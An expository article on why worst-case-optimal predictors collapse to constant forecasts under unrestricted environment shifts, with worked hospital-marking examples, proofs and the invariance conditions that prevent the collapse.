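# Why worst-case-optimal predictors collapse to constant outputs under unrestricted environment shifts, and which invariance assumptions prevent it

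## Background: environments, causal direction and worst-case risk

Minimax prediction, used in statistics and machine learning when conditions may change, means choosing the prediction rule with the lowest error under the worst of a specified set of conditions. The more common method is to choose the rule with the lowest average error on past cases. The minimax choice depends heavily on which conditions are in the set, and also on whether the rule predicts an outcome from its causes or from its effects.

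Many of the motivating cases come from medicine. In 2018 Zech and colleagues trained a model to diagnose pneumonia using chest X-rays from one hospital, and its performance dropped significantly on X-rays from other hospitals. *I-SPEC* (2020), a paper on building models that are robust to such shifts, cites this failure as one motivation.

Collapsed lungs illustrate the causal side of the problem. Doctors treat many of them with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and shows up on later X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues noted that most of the collapsed-lung images in their data show a drain, so those patients had already been treated. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues report in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026)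 that Oakden-Rayner's network scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of ill from healthy. Pedersen's team tested a different model and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. But the size of that gap is uncertain, because three of the five images they checked by eye contained a drain that the automatic labels had missed. A drain is evidence of a collapsed lung only because hospitals use drains to treat collapsed lungs, so the association can change if hospitals change their practice.

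### Risk in one environment and in many

A prediction problem has a *target* $Y$, the quantity to be predicted, and *features* $X$, the measurements available when the prediction is made. A *predictor* is a function $f$ that maps the features to a prediction $f(X)$. A *loss* measures the error of a single prediction, such as the squared loss $(Y - f(X))^2$.

An *environment* $e$ is a joint distribution of features and target, which fixes how often each combination of values occurs. One hospital is an environment, and so is one year at the same hospital. The *risk* of a predictor in an environment is its expected loss on cases drawn from that environment.

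The *environment class* $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of environments the predictor might face. It usually extends well beyond the data. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the example of records from ten countries, where the class might contain every country in the world, and of economic data up to today, where it might contain all future periods as well. A predictor's *worst-case risk* is its highest risk over the class, and a *minimax predictor* is one whose worst-case risk is as low as possible. In symbols, it solves

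$$\min_f \; \sup_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \; \mathbb{E}_e\big[\text{loss}(Y, f(X))\big].$$

The inner part of the formula is the largest risk that a fixed predictor $f$ has across the environments. It is written as a supremum (sup) to include the case where the risks approach a ceiling without reaching it. The outer part searches over all predictors for the one that makes this worst-case risk smallest. The supremum is often described figuratively as an adversary who sees $f$ and picks the environment where its risk is highest.

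Training on pooled data minimizes average risk rather than worst-case risk. Suppose nine tenths of the records come from a large hospital and one tenth from a small one, and a predictor has risk 0.10 at the first and 0.40 at the second. Its pooled risk is only 0.13, but its worst-case risk is 0.40. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) describes this contrast and adapts random forests to minimize the worst-case risk over the observed training environments. The resulting guarantee also covers any mixture of those environments, because a mixture's risk is a weighted average of their risks and so cannot exceed the largest. The guarantee does not automatically extend to a hospital that differs from every such mixture. Extending it requires some account of how environments come to differ.

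### Mechanisms and interventions

Causal models provide one. A *structural causal model* writes each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term of its own, with the noise terms independent of one another. Jakobsen's thesis *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) gives the general definition. Three variables are enough here:

$$C := N_C, \qquad Y := f_Y(C, N_Y), \qquad X := f_X(Y, N_X).$$

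The sign $:=$ means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side. Each of the three assignments, including its noise, is the *mechanism* of the variable on its left. The causal graph is $C \to Y \to X$, so $C$ is the causal parent of $Y$ and lies upstream of it, while $X$ lies downstream. For example, let $C$ be exposure to an infection, $Y$ the illness, and $X$ a mark that staff put in the patient's record.

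An *intervention* replaces the mechanism of one variable and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. The new mechanism may no longer depend on the old causes, as when a hospital marks records by coin toss, or it may depend on them differently, as when staff still mark the records of ill patients but make more mistakes.

Why does an intervention on $X$ leave the production of $Y$ alone? The model splits the joint distribution into one factor for each mechanism,

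$$p(c, y, x) = p(c)\; p(y \mid c)\; p(x \mid y),$$

and an intervention on $X$ swaps only the last factor for some other $\tilde{p}(x \mid y)$. Whatever the new factor is, its probabilities add up to 1 for each value of $y$. Summing over $x$ therefore gives back $p(c)\,p(y \mid c)$, exactly as before. In the hospital, a new rule about marking records makes nobody ill and cures nobody. The general version, in *Causality in the human niche* (2025), is that the effects of a local intervention spread to the descendants of the variable and to nothing else.

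This separability is an assumption about the world, known as autonomy or modularity. Bühlmann traces the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. The assumption can be wrong. For example, if nurses watch marked patients more closely, the mark affects how those patients fare, and a model that predicts their later health must include an arrow out of $X$ as well as one into it. According to Jakobsen's thesis, observational data cannot refute the causal assumptions, so they rest on expert judgement.

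An intervention on $X$ leaves the mechanism of $Y$ unchanged but can still change the probability of $Y$ *given* $X$, which a predictor based on $X$ relies on. For example, if staff start marking records at random, just as many patients are ill as before, but a marked patient is no longer more likely to be ill than an unmarked one. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021) draw the same distinction in a more general model with hidden variables in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*.

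Schölkopf and colleagues argued in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) that a change in the distribution of a cause is no reason to expect a change in the distribution of the effect given that cause. If exposure to the infection becomes more common, for example, the chance of illness after exposure can stay the same. But predicting the illness from $X$ means predicting a cause from its effect. This requires combining the frequency of the illness with the marking mechanism by Bayes' rule, so a change in either one alters the result.

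Many of the mechanisms that vary between hospitals are human policies. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, discuss a model of death from pneumonia that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. The hospital had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. The study was originally meant to help decide whom to admit, and because that decision comes before any intensive care, following the model would have been dangerous. Subbaswamy and colleagues define an *arbitrary shift* in a variable's mechanism as one after which the variable may have any distribution given its direct causes. An environment class that allows arbitrary shifts in the mechanism of $X$ is unrestricted with respect to $X$, even though the mechanisms of $C$ and $Y$ stay fixed.

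Christiansen and colleagues describe a common way to define a class of environments without a causal model, which is to include every distribution within some distance of the training distribution, under a chosen measure of distance. This can produce a very different set of plausible environments from the one a causal model gives. Reversing the marking policy changes only one mechanism but moves the joint distribution far from the training distribution. Distributions within a small distance, however, may differ slightly in every mechanism at once, including the mechanism of the illness.

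### The running example

Let $Y$ be 1 if a patient is ill and 0 if not, each with probability 1/2. The record does not include $C$, so the only feature is the mark $X$, which is 1 if present and 0 if absent. $X$ differs from $Y$ with probability $\varepsilon$, the *flip rate*, for both ill and healthy patients.

The flip rate depends on hospital policy. If staff mark ill patients carefully, $\varepsilon$ might be 0.02. If they mark half of all patients for a billing reason unrelated to the illness, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. If they use the same mark for patients whom the doctors have cleared, $\varepsilon$ is close to 1. Each environment in the example is one value of $\varepsilon$, and an environment class is a set of these values. An intervention on $X$ can turn any environment into any other.

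The example is simplified, but marks do mislead real classifiers. *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* cites a dermatology study in which skin markings raised the melanoma scores that neural networks gave to harmless moles, which increased the rate of false alarms.

The prediction is a number $q$ between 0 and 1, the stated probability that the patient is ill, and the loss is $(y - q)^2$. A loss for probability forecasts is *strictly proper* if stating the true probability gives a lower expected loss than any other forecast (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Squared loss on a yes/no outcome is strictly proper, but zero–one loss, where all that matters about a forecast is which side of 1/2 it falls on, is not (*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, 2023).

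The training hospital has $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, under a strictly proper loss, the best forecast from a feature is the true conditional probability given that feature. For a marked patient this is

$$P(Y = 1 \mid X = 1) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9,$$

and for an unmarked patient it is 0.1 by the same calculation. So the training-optimal predictor says 0.9 when it finds a mark and 0.1 when it does not. In nine cases out of ten the mark is right, the forecast misses by 0.1 and the loss is 0.01. In the tenth case the forecast misses by 0.9 and the loss is 0.81. The risk is

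$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.81 = 0.09.$$

A predictor that ignores the mark and predicts 1/2 for every patient is always off by exactly 1/2. Its loss is therefore 0.25 for each patient, and its risk is 0.25 in every environment, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. Since half the patients are ill, 1/2 is also the best constant prediction.

Using the mark cuts the risk from 0.25 to 0.09 at the training hospital, but can raise it elsewhere. At a hospital with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 are off by 0.9 half the time, so their risk is $0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.81 = 0.41$. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the risk is 0.81. Patients at these hospitals are ill exactly as often as those in training, and only the paperwork differs.

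### Why anyone minimises worst-case risk

Worst-case risk is usually chosen because the distribution over environments is unknown. A developer who sells one model to many hospitals may have no sensible way to assign probabilities to their future marking policies, and so cannot minimise an average over environments. A bound on worst-case risk needs no such probabilities, and it holds for each hospital in the class individually. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a survey of decision-making when the distribution is uncertain, credits the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. It also connects the approach to ambiguity aversion: many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mixture, even if the odds on the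 unknown urn may be as good or better.

The usual objection to worst-case optimization is that it is too cautious. Kuhn and colleagues note that a class defined only by a mean and a variance always includes implausible distributions that plentiful historical data would safely rule out, and a minimax decision has to guard against those too. Similarly, Subbaswamy and colleagues find that predictive models that are stable under arbitrary shifts can do worse in the average environment than models that are not. How much average performance to give up for stability then depends on how seriously one takes the possibility of a large shift.

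The size of the class therefore matters, and some methods make it an explicit setting. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) starts from two training environments and builds a nested family of classes indexed by $\gamma \geq 0$. Larger values of $\gamma$ admit larger departures from the training data in the directions in which the two environments already differ. For a linear predictor under squared loss, the worst-case risk over the class exactly equals the average training risk plus $\gamma/2$ times a penalty, which grows as the predictor's coefficients move away from a solution that depends only on the differences between the two environments. At $\gamma = 0$, the minimax predictor is ordinary least squares on the pooled data. As $\gamma$ increases, the penalty increasingly outweighs the average fit to the training data.

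Adding environments to a class cannot lower a predictor's worst-case risk, because that risk is a maximum over the class. Christiansen and colleagues remark that generalization becomes impossible if the test distribution may be arbitrary. In the running example, the mark is correct for nine out of ten training patients and stays in the record at every hospital. Yet the minimax predictor relies on the mark less as the class admits more environments, and once the class contains every flip rate from 0 to 1, it ignores the mark and predicts 1/2 for everyone.

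## Why an unrestricted adversary forces a constant prediction

The proof that the minimax predictor ignores the mark requires one assumption about how often patients are ill and another about which marking policies the class contains. It does not use the mark's 90% accuracy at the training hospital.

### The theorem and its proof

Let $c^*$ be the best constant and $r^*$ its risk:

$$r^* = \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}(Y, c^*)] = \min_c \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}(Y, c)].$$

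In the running example $c^* = 1/2$ and $r^* = 0.25$. The theorem has two premises, for a loss that depends only on the target and the prediction:

1. *Fixed frequency.* The target has the same distribution in every environment of the class. Half the patients are ill at every hospital.
2. *An uninformative environment.* The class contains at least one environment $e_0$ in which $X$ is independent of $Y$. One hospital marks its records by coin toss.

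Under these premises no predictor based on $X$ has a worst-case risk below $r^*$, and the best constant attains $r^*$.

To prove it, take any predictor $f$ and look at its risk in $e_0$. Among the patients there with $X = x$, the target has its usual distribution, because $X$ carries no information about it. All these patients receive the same prediction $f(x)$. For them $f(x)$ is simply a constant, so it cannot do better than the best one:

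$$R_{e_0}(f) = \sum_x P_{e_0}(x)\, \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}(Y, f(x))] \;\geq\; \sum_x P_{e_0}(x)\, r^* = r^*.$$

The worst-case risk of $f$ is at least its risk in $e_0$, which is at least $r^*$. The best constant, $c^*$, has risk $\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}(Y, c^*)] = r^*$ in every environment because the distribution of $Y$ never changes. Its worst-case risk is therefore $r^*$, so it is a minimax predictor.

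For squared loss the inequality becomes an exact formula:

$$R_{e_0}(f) = \text{Var}(Y) + \mathbb{E}_{e_0}\big[(f(X) - \mathbb{E}[Y])^2\big].$$

The 0.9/0.1 predictor is 0.4 away from 1/2 for every patient, so its risk at the coin-toss hospital is $0.25 + 0.4^2 = 0.41$.

The proof does not use a hospital that reverses the marks. If the class contains only the training hospital, with flip rate 0.1, and the coin-toss hospital, the minimax predictor is already the constant 1/2, with a worst-case risk of 0.25. Adding the reversed hospital raises the worst-case risk of the 0.9/0.1 predictor from 0.41 to 0.81 but does not change the minimax predictor or its worst-case risk.

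The uninformative environment can be a mixture of members of the class rather than a member itself. For example, if two hospitals have flip rates of 0.1 and 0.9, neither marks at random, but pooling their records in equal parts gives a flip rate of 0.5. A predictor's risk on the pool is at least 0.25 and is the average of its risks at the two hospitals, so at least one of those two risks is 0.25 or more. Grünwald and Halpern (2014) remark in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* that, in general, adding all mixtures to a class leaves the minimax ranking of decision rules unchanged.

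Grünwald and Halpern had already published the basic result in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, a 2004 paper cited here as Grünwald and Halpern (2014). Their example is a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis after learning the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but the doctor does not know which. If the class contains every joint distribution of address and disease that agrees with the known frequency of the disease, then ignoring the address when choosing a treatment is minimax. This holds for any loss that depends only on the disease and the treatment.

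Later proofs use the same construction in more general settings. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) starts from an invariant feature set. For each environment in its class, it constructs a companion environment in which the remaining features keep their own distribution but are independent of the target and the invariant features. No predictor can use the remaining features to improve its predictions in the companion. If the invariant set is empty, the companion is an uninformative environment and the optimal prediction is the mean of $Y$. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (2018) applies this construction to problems with a known causal graph.

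*When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) generalizes this construction to a condition on the class of environments. Let $h(X)$ be a summary of the features such that the distribution of the target $Y$ given $h(X)$ is the same in every environment. The paper calls $h$ controllable if, for each environment, the class also contains a modified version in which $X$ provides no information about $Y$ beyond $h(X)$. If $h$ is controllable, the mean of $Y$ given $h(X)$ is a minimax predictor. When $h$ is constant, invariance means that the frequency of $Y$ is the same in every environment, and controllability means that the class contains environments in which $X$ is uninformative about $Y$.

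### The worst case, patient by patient

"Unrestricted" can mean two things here. An administrator might order staff to put the same entry in every record, or staff who have seen the diagnosis might choose the entry separately for each patient.

The administrator's order is a *point intervention*, which sets $X$ to one value $x$ for everybody. Every patient then receives the prediction $f(x)$, and the worst order gives a risk of

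$$\sup_x \; \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}(Y, f(x))].$$

If all records carry the mark, the 0.9/0.1 predictor gives everyone a forecast of 0.9. The ill half of the patients incur a loss of 0.01 each and the healthy half 0.81, for a risk of 0.41. If no record carries the mark, the risk is again 0.41. Both are uninformative environments, since an entry that all patients share cannot tell them apart. (They lie outside the one-number family of flip rates, because the mark is now always right for one group and always wrong for the other.)

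Staff who know the diagnosis can do more damage. They control the whole mechanism $P(X \mid Y)$, and the risk is

$$\sum_y P(y) \sum_x P(x \mid y)\, \text{loss}(y, f(x)).$$

For each $y$, the inner sum is a weighted average of losses. It is largest when all the weight sits on the value of $x$ that produces the largest loss for that $y$. The supremum therefore moves inside the expectation, and the worst-case risk becomes

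$$\mathbb{E}_Y\Big[\sup_x \; \text{loss}(Y, f(x))\Big].$$

The worst case for the 0.9/0.1 predictor is an environment where staff leave every ill patient unmarked and mark every healthy one. The loss is then 0.81 for every patient, so the average loss is also 0.81.

The best constant bounds both expressions from below:

$$\mathbb{E}_Y\Big[\sup_x \text{loss}(Y, f(x))\Big] \;\geq\; \sup_x \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}(Y, f(x))] \;\geq\; r^*.$$

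The left inequality holds because an adversary who picks $x$ separately for each patient can always pick the same $x$ for all. The right inequality holds because $f(x)$ is a constant once $x$ is fixed. If $f$ is the best constant, all three quantities are equal. The diagnosing staff's extra power makes a bad predictor do worse, but it cannot raise the optimal value above $r^*$.

### When the constant is the only minimax predictor

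Christiansen and colleagues warn that a minimax problem of this kind may have no solution, or several. Here a solution exists whenever there is a best constant. Whether other predictors do equally well in the worst case depends on the loss and on which values of $X$ occur in uninformative environments.

A non-constant predictor can also be minimax if some value of $X$ is informative in every environment where it occurs. Suppose one hospital writes 0 or 1 in the record by coin toss, while another writes a star for every ill patient and 0 for every healthy one. A predictor that gives a probability of illness of 1/2 for 0 and 1, and of 1 for a star, has risk 0.25 at the first hospital and 0.125 at the second. Its worst-case risk equals that of the constant, so it is also minimax, and it is the better choice because it has lower risk at the second hospital. It can use the star safely because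 no hospital in the class assigns stars at random.

If the adversary can use point interventions to set $X$ to any value $x$, the unique minimax predictor is constant at every $x$. Under squared loss, setting $X = x$ gives a risk of $\text{Var}(Y) + (f(x) - \mathbb{E}[Y])^2$. If $f$ differs from the mean at even one $x$, the adversary picks that $x$ and the worst-case risk rises above $r^*$. For a continuous feature, such as a laboratory reading, this result is stronger than the one from an uninformative environment in which the reading has a smooth distribution. In that environment, a predictor could differ from the mean at isolated readings without changing its risk, so its values are determined only almost everywhere.

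Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, use this argument to prove a uniqueness theorem. In their model, the target does not cause any of the features, and the adversary can set all the features to any values. The only minimax predictor is then the target's causal mechanism without its noise. The argument also applies to a downstream feature, because setting $X$ removes its dependence on $Y$. The target then has its ordinary distribution at every $x$, so the minimax predictor is the constant instead of the causal mechanism.

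The loss must also have a unique best constant prediction, as strictly proper losses do for a yes/no target. For numerical targets, *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) uses the corresponding condition that the true mean of $Y$ has a lower expected loss than any other prediction. Squared loss meets this condition.

Zero–one loss is not strictly proper, and with balanced labels it gives every deterministic predictor the same worst-case risk. Suppose the predictor must declare each patient ill or healthy, with loss 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. After a point intervention, every patient receives the same declaration, which is wrong for half of them. The worst-case risk is therefore 1/2, even for the predictor that follows the mark. Even if the class contains only the training hospital and the coin-toss hospital, there is no reason to drop the mark,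 since following it has risk 0.1 at the first and 0.5 at the second, while the constant has risk 0.5 at both.

Letting the adversary choose $P(X \mid Y)$ freely breaks this tie. If a deterministic predictor gives different answers for different marks, staff can give every patient a mark that makes the prediction wrong, and the risk is 1. A randomized predictor that declares illness with probability $a(x)$ has worst-case risk $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(\max_x a(x) - \min_x a(x))$, which equals 1/2 only when $a$ is constant, meaning that the predictor ignores the mark. Unbalanced labels also break the tie. If two thirds of patients are ill, declaring everyone ill has risk 1/3, while a predictor that declares patients with some mark $x$ healthy has risk 2/3 when the adversary gives everyone that mark.

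### Adversaries who also control the target

So far the frequency of illness has been fixed. If 20% of patients are ill, the best constant forecast is 0.2, with a risk of $0.2 \times 0.64 + 0.8 \times 0.04 = 0.16$. If the adversary can also change the frequency, the risk of that forecast rises to 0.64 in a hospital where everyone is ill. The minimax forecast is then 0.5, which has a loss of 0.25 whether a patient is ill or not, so its risk is the same at every frequency.

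An adversary who controls both $X$ and $Y$ can put all the probability on the worst pair $(x, y)$, so the worst-case risk is $\sup_{x,y} \text{loss}(y, f(x))$. If $Y$ lies between $a$ and $b$ and the loss is squared error, the minimax prediction is the centre of the range, $(a+b)/2$, with a worst-case risk of $((b-a)/2)^2$. This prediction depends only on $a$ and $b$, so the data aren't used even to estimate a mean.

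| What the adversary chooses | Worst-case risk of $f$ | Risk of the 0.9/0.1 predictor, half of patients ill | Minimax forecast, 20% ill in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value of $X$ for everybody | $\sup_x \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}(Y, f(x))]$ | 0.41 | 0.2 |
| $P(X \mid Y)$ | $\mathbb{E}_Y[\sup_x \text{loss}(Y, f(x))]$ | 0.81 | 0.2 |
| $P(X \mid Y)$ and the frequency of $Y$ | $\sup_{x,y} \text{loss}(y, f(x))$ | 0.81 | 0.5 |

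If the adversary has only partial control and can set the frequency of illness anywhere from 10% to 30%, the minimax forecast is 0.3, the end of the interval nearer to 1/2. Its risk is 0.21 when 30% are ill and 0.13 when 10% are. The hardest frequency in the interval determines the forecast for all the others. In *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) raises the more general concern that noisier environments dominate the worst-case risk, which may therefore be the same for two predictors that differ only in easier environments.

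If $Y$ has no upper or lower limit and the adversary may choose its distribution, every predictor has infinite worst-case risk under squared loss, because the adversary can place the target arbitrarily far from any prediction. The minimax criterion therefore provides no basis for choosing between predictors.

An unbounded mechanism for $X$ is much less harmful than an unbounded target. In Arjovsky's example, the target is $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$ and the downstream feature is $X_2 = \beta Y + \text{noise}$, where $X_1$ and both noise terms are standard normal variables and $\beta$ may be any real number. Suppose the predictor uses only $X_2$. The best constant prediction is 0, with risk 2. A linear predictor $wX_2$ has risk $2(1 - w\beta)^2 + w^2$, which is unbounded over $\beta$ unless $w = 0$. Fitting it at $\beta = 10$ gives a weight of about 0.1 and a risk of about 0.01. At $\beta = -200$,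 the same predictor has a risk of about 874.

The optimal predictor in this example would still collapse to a constant if predictions were capped, even though a cap makes the worst-case risk finite. The class contains $\beta = 0$, where $X_2$ is pure noise and no function of it has a risk below 2. At $\beta = 0$ the fitted predictor's risk is 2.01, barely worse than the constant's, and that environment alone determines the optimal worst-case risk.

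The calculations above assume that the adversary commits to an environment before anyone sees a patient's mark. Grünwald and Halpern compare this with a game in which the adversary chooses after the mark appears. Suppose two thirds of patients are ill and the loss is zero–one. If the adversary commits in advance, the best rule declares everyone ill and errs one time in three. But for any mark, some environment in the class makes illness certain for patients with that mark, and another makes it impossible. If the adversary can choose between them after seeing the mark, the predictor can do no better than toss a coin, with a risk of 1/2. For the same reason, under squared loss with 20% of patients ill, the optimal forecast moves from 0.2 to 0.5 when the adversary chooses late, as it does when the adversary controls the frequency of illness.

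### Testing the premises

Grünwald and Halpern state a general theorem that allows the distribution of $Y$ to vary across the class of environments. Suppose that for each distribution of $Y$ in the class, the class also contains an environment with that distribution in which $X$ is independent of $Y$. Then at least one minimax rule ignores $X$.

As worded, the condition is slightly too weak. Suppose 80% of patients are ill at an infectious-disease hospital that stamps every record, and 20% are ill at a general clinic that stamps none. The stamp is uninformative within each institution, so the condition holds, but the stamp still identifies the institution. A predictor that outputs 0.8 with a stamp and 0.2 without has a risk of 0.16 at both, whereas the best rule that ignores the stamp has a worst-case risk of 0.25. The conclusion follows if the uninformative environments share one distribution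 of $X$, so that $X$ cannot reveal which one a patient comes from, and an adversary with full control over both variables can always arrange this.

With a fixed frequency, the other premise is close to necessary as well as sufficient. Grünwald and Halpern show that the lowest worst-case risk equals the risk the adversary can guarantee by drawing the environment at random from a mixture that the predictor knows. If $X$ retains some information about a yes/no target in every such mixture, the best predictor for that mixture beats the constant under squared loss, and so the minimax value lies below $r^*$. (This takes finitely many feature values and a class that includes its limit points.)

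In the Monty Hall problem, a car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and the contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, then opens door 2 or door 3 and always reveals a goat. The opened door is causally downstream of the car's location, and the host may follow any policy for choosing between the two doors when the car is behind door 1. But because he can never open the door that hides the car, no permitted policy makes the opened door independent of the car's location, so the contestant should not ignore which door he opens. Whatever the host's policy, switching loses one time in three, while staying with door 1 loses two times in three.

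One stable mechanism can make an unstable feature useful for prediction. *Robust Causal Domain Adaptation in a Simple Diagnostic Setting* (Van Ommen, 2019) considers diagnosing lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. The policy for prescribing aspirin may depend on the cancer in any way, but the effect of cancer and aspirin on pain is the same everywhere. In the numerical version, half the patients have cancer. Pain occurs in half of those who have both cancer and aspirin or neither, and in all of the others. The only invariant feature set is the empty one, which would suggest a constant forecast of 1/2.

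The minimax predictor does considerably better, because the adversary cannot make aspirin uninformative without making pain informative. Among patients without pain, exactly those who take aspirin have cancer, so the aspirin record determines the diagnosis. Among patients with pain, the forecast under squared loss is about 0.59 for those without aspirin and 0.41 for those with it. For a patient with neither cancer nor aspirin, there is an even chance of no pain and no loss, and otherwise the loss is $0.59^2$, which gives an average of about 0.17. For a patient without cancer who takes aspirin, the loss is $0.41^2$, also about 0.17. By symmetry, the average loss is the same for patients with cancer, so the risk is about 0.17 under every prescribing policy, against 0.25 for the constant prediction.

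The collapse is also partial when the features keep some stable information. If a predictor observes causes of $Y$, for instance, the unrestricted adversary makes it drop the downstream variable and keep the causes. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) proves a related result for features that depend on both the target and a nuisance, a variable whose association with the target changes between environments. If the class contains an environment where target and nuisance are independent, the best predictor for that environment is minimax under further conditions, and it is generally not a constant. One condition is that a predictor fitted where the two are associated does worse, in some environment in the class, than a forecast that uses no features.

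Finally, the loss must not depend on $X$. Grünwald and Halpern give a counterexample that fits the running example. Suppose the predictor declares each patient ill or healthy, and an error has loss 2 if the mark was also wrong and 1 if the mark was right. Half the patients are ill. Declaring everyone ill is an error for the healthy half, and the adversary can mark all of them wrongly, so the risk reaches 1. A better rule follows the mark with probability 1/3 and contradicts it with probability 2/3. The expected loss is then $\tfrac13 \times 2$ for a patient with a wrong mark and $\tfrac23 \times 1$ for a patient with a correct one, so the risk is 2/3 in every environment. The constant prediction does worse here because its risk is no longer the same in every environment.

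### Does the theorem discredit the criterion?

A critic might say that this refutes minimax prediction, since the recommended predictor ignores a free and usually accurate mark to guard against an adversary who does not exist. The critic could also cite the statistician I. J. Good, who proved a classical theorem that a decision-maker should never ignore free information.

Good's theorem, however, assumes a single probability distribution over everything that might happen. Grünwald and Halpern point out that it does not conflict with their result, in which the decision-maker has a set of distributions and no probabilities over the set. Even with such probabilities, the decision-maker may still ignore the information. In their example, a Bayesian has a uniform prior over the chance of a mark for ill patients and the chance for healthy ones. Before seeing any labelled records, this Bayesian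 gives the same forecast with or without a mark, because the prior gives equal weight to helpful and misleading marks and their effects cancel.

Averages in the running example behave the same way. The risk of the 0.9/0.1 predictor is $0.01 + 0.8\varepsilon$, which is linear in the flip rate, so its average over hospitals depends only on the average flip rate. If that average is 1/2, the predictor's average risk is 0.41 and the constant is better, even without considering the worst case. If it is 0.2, the predictor's average risk is 0.17 and the predictor is better than the constant. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a result similar to the 1/2 case for linear models in which a downstream feature depends on the target through a coefficient that varies at random around zero. On average over new environments, regression on the pooled training data has a higher squared error than regression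 on the invariant features alone.

The adversary can also be real. Kühne and colleagues describe an insurer that sets premiums partly by the colour of a customer's car. Colour may correlate with claims, but once customers can query the price, they can choose the colour with the lowest premium without changing their chance of an accident. These customers want to lower their premiums, not maximize the insurer's error, so the worst-case risk is an upper bound on the insurer's actual risk, and sometimes a loose one.

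Some cases from biology involve no strategic behaviour. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues predicted the activity of yeast genes from that of other genes, and tested the predictions on experiments in which one of the predictor genes had been deleted. In 269 cases, which the team chose to be difficult, the deleted gene correlated strongly with the target but did not cause it. Ordinary regression did poorly on these, and predicting the mean did comparatively well. In another 39 cases the deleted gene was a cause of the target, and ordinary regression worked well.

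The constant prediction also has an advantage that Grünwald and Halpern call reliability, which means that its actual risk matches the risk its user expects. Someone who always predicts 1/2 expects a risk of 0.25 and gets it at every hospital. With the 0.9/0.1 predictor, the user expects a risk of 0.09 based on the training data, but the actual risk may be 0.81.

Worst-case prediction does lead to an absurd result when the adversary moves after $X$ is observed. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld observed that someone who recalculates the worst case after each observation would pay to avoid seeing $X$. If two thirds of patients are ill, such a person errs one time in three without seeing $X$ and one time in two after seeing it. A predictor chosen in advance avoids this problem because it can ignore $X$. For this reason, Grünwald and Halpern defend choosing the whole rule in advance, though they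 grant that other criteria, such as regret, may sometimes be more suitable.

The remaining objection is to the class. Training data enter the theorem only through the frequency of $Y$. A million records with a flip rate of 0.1 would affect the minimax predictor no more than ten would, because the class includes a hospital with a flip rate of 0.5 either way. Most people who find the constant prediction absurd do not consider such a hospital a serious possibility. They think that marking policies have reasons behind them, that these reasons are similar from place to place, and that a flip rate of 0.1 in one hospital makes 0.5 in the next unlikely. The unrestricted class reflects none of these beliefs. Anyone who holds them and still wants a worst-case guarantee has to state which flip rates the class excludes.

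## How large a shift must be before the feature is dropped

Suppose no hospital in the class has a flip rate above some maximum $m$, which is below 1/2. Take the predictor that says $1/2 + t$ for a marked patient and $1/2 - t$ for an unmarked one. Its forecast misses by $1/2 - t$ when the mark is right and by $1/2 + t$ when the mark is wrong, so its risk is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\left(\tfrac12 - t\right)^2 + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac12 + t\right)^2 = \tfrac14 + t^2 - t(1 - 2\varepsilon).$$

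For positive $t$, the risk rises with $\varepsilon$, so the worst hospital is the one with $\varepsilon = m$. The best choice there is $t = (1-2m)/2$, which gives forecasts of $1-m$ and $m$ and a risk of $m(1-m)$. These forecasts are the true conditional probabilities at that hospital, so no predictor does better there. Their risk is lower at every other hospital in the class, so they are minimax.

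| Highest flip rate $m$ | Minimax forecasts | Worst-case risk | Risk at the training hospital | Worst-case risk of the 0.9/0.1 predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

As the maximum $m$ increases, the forecasts move steadily towards 1/2. They reach it at $m = 1/2$, when the class first contains the uninformative environment that the collapse theorem requires. For any smaller $m$, the minimax predictor uses the mark.

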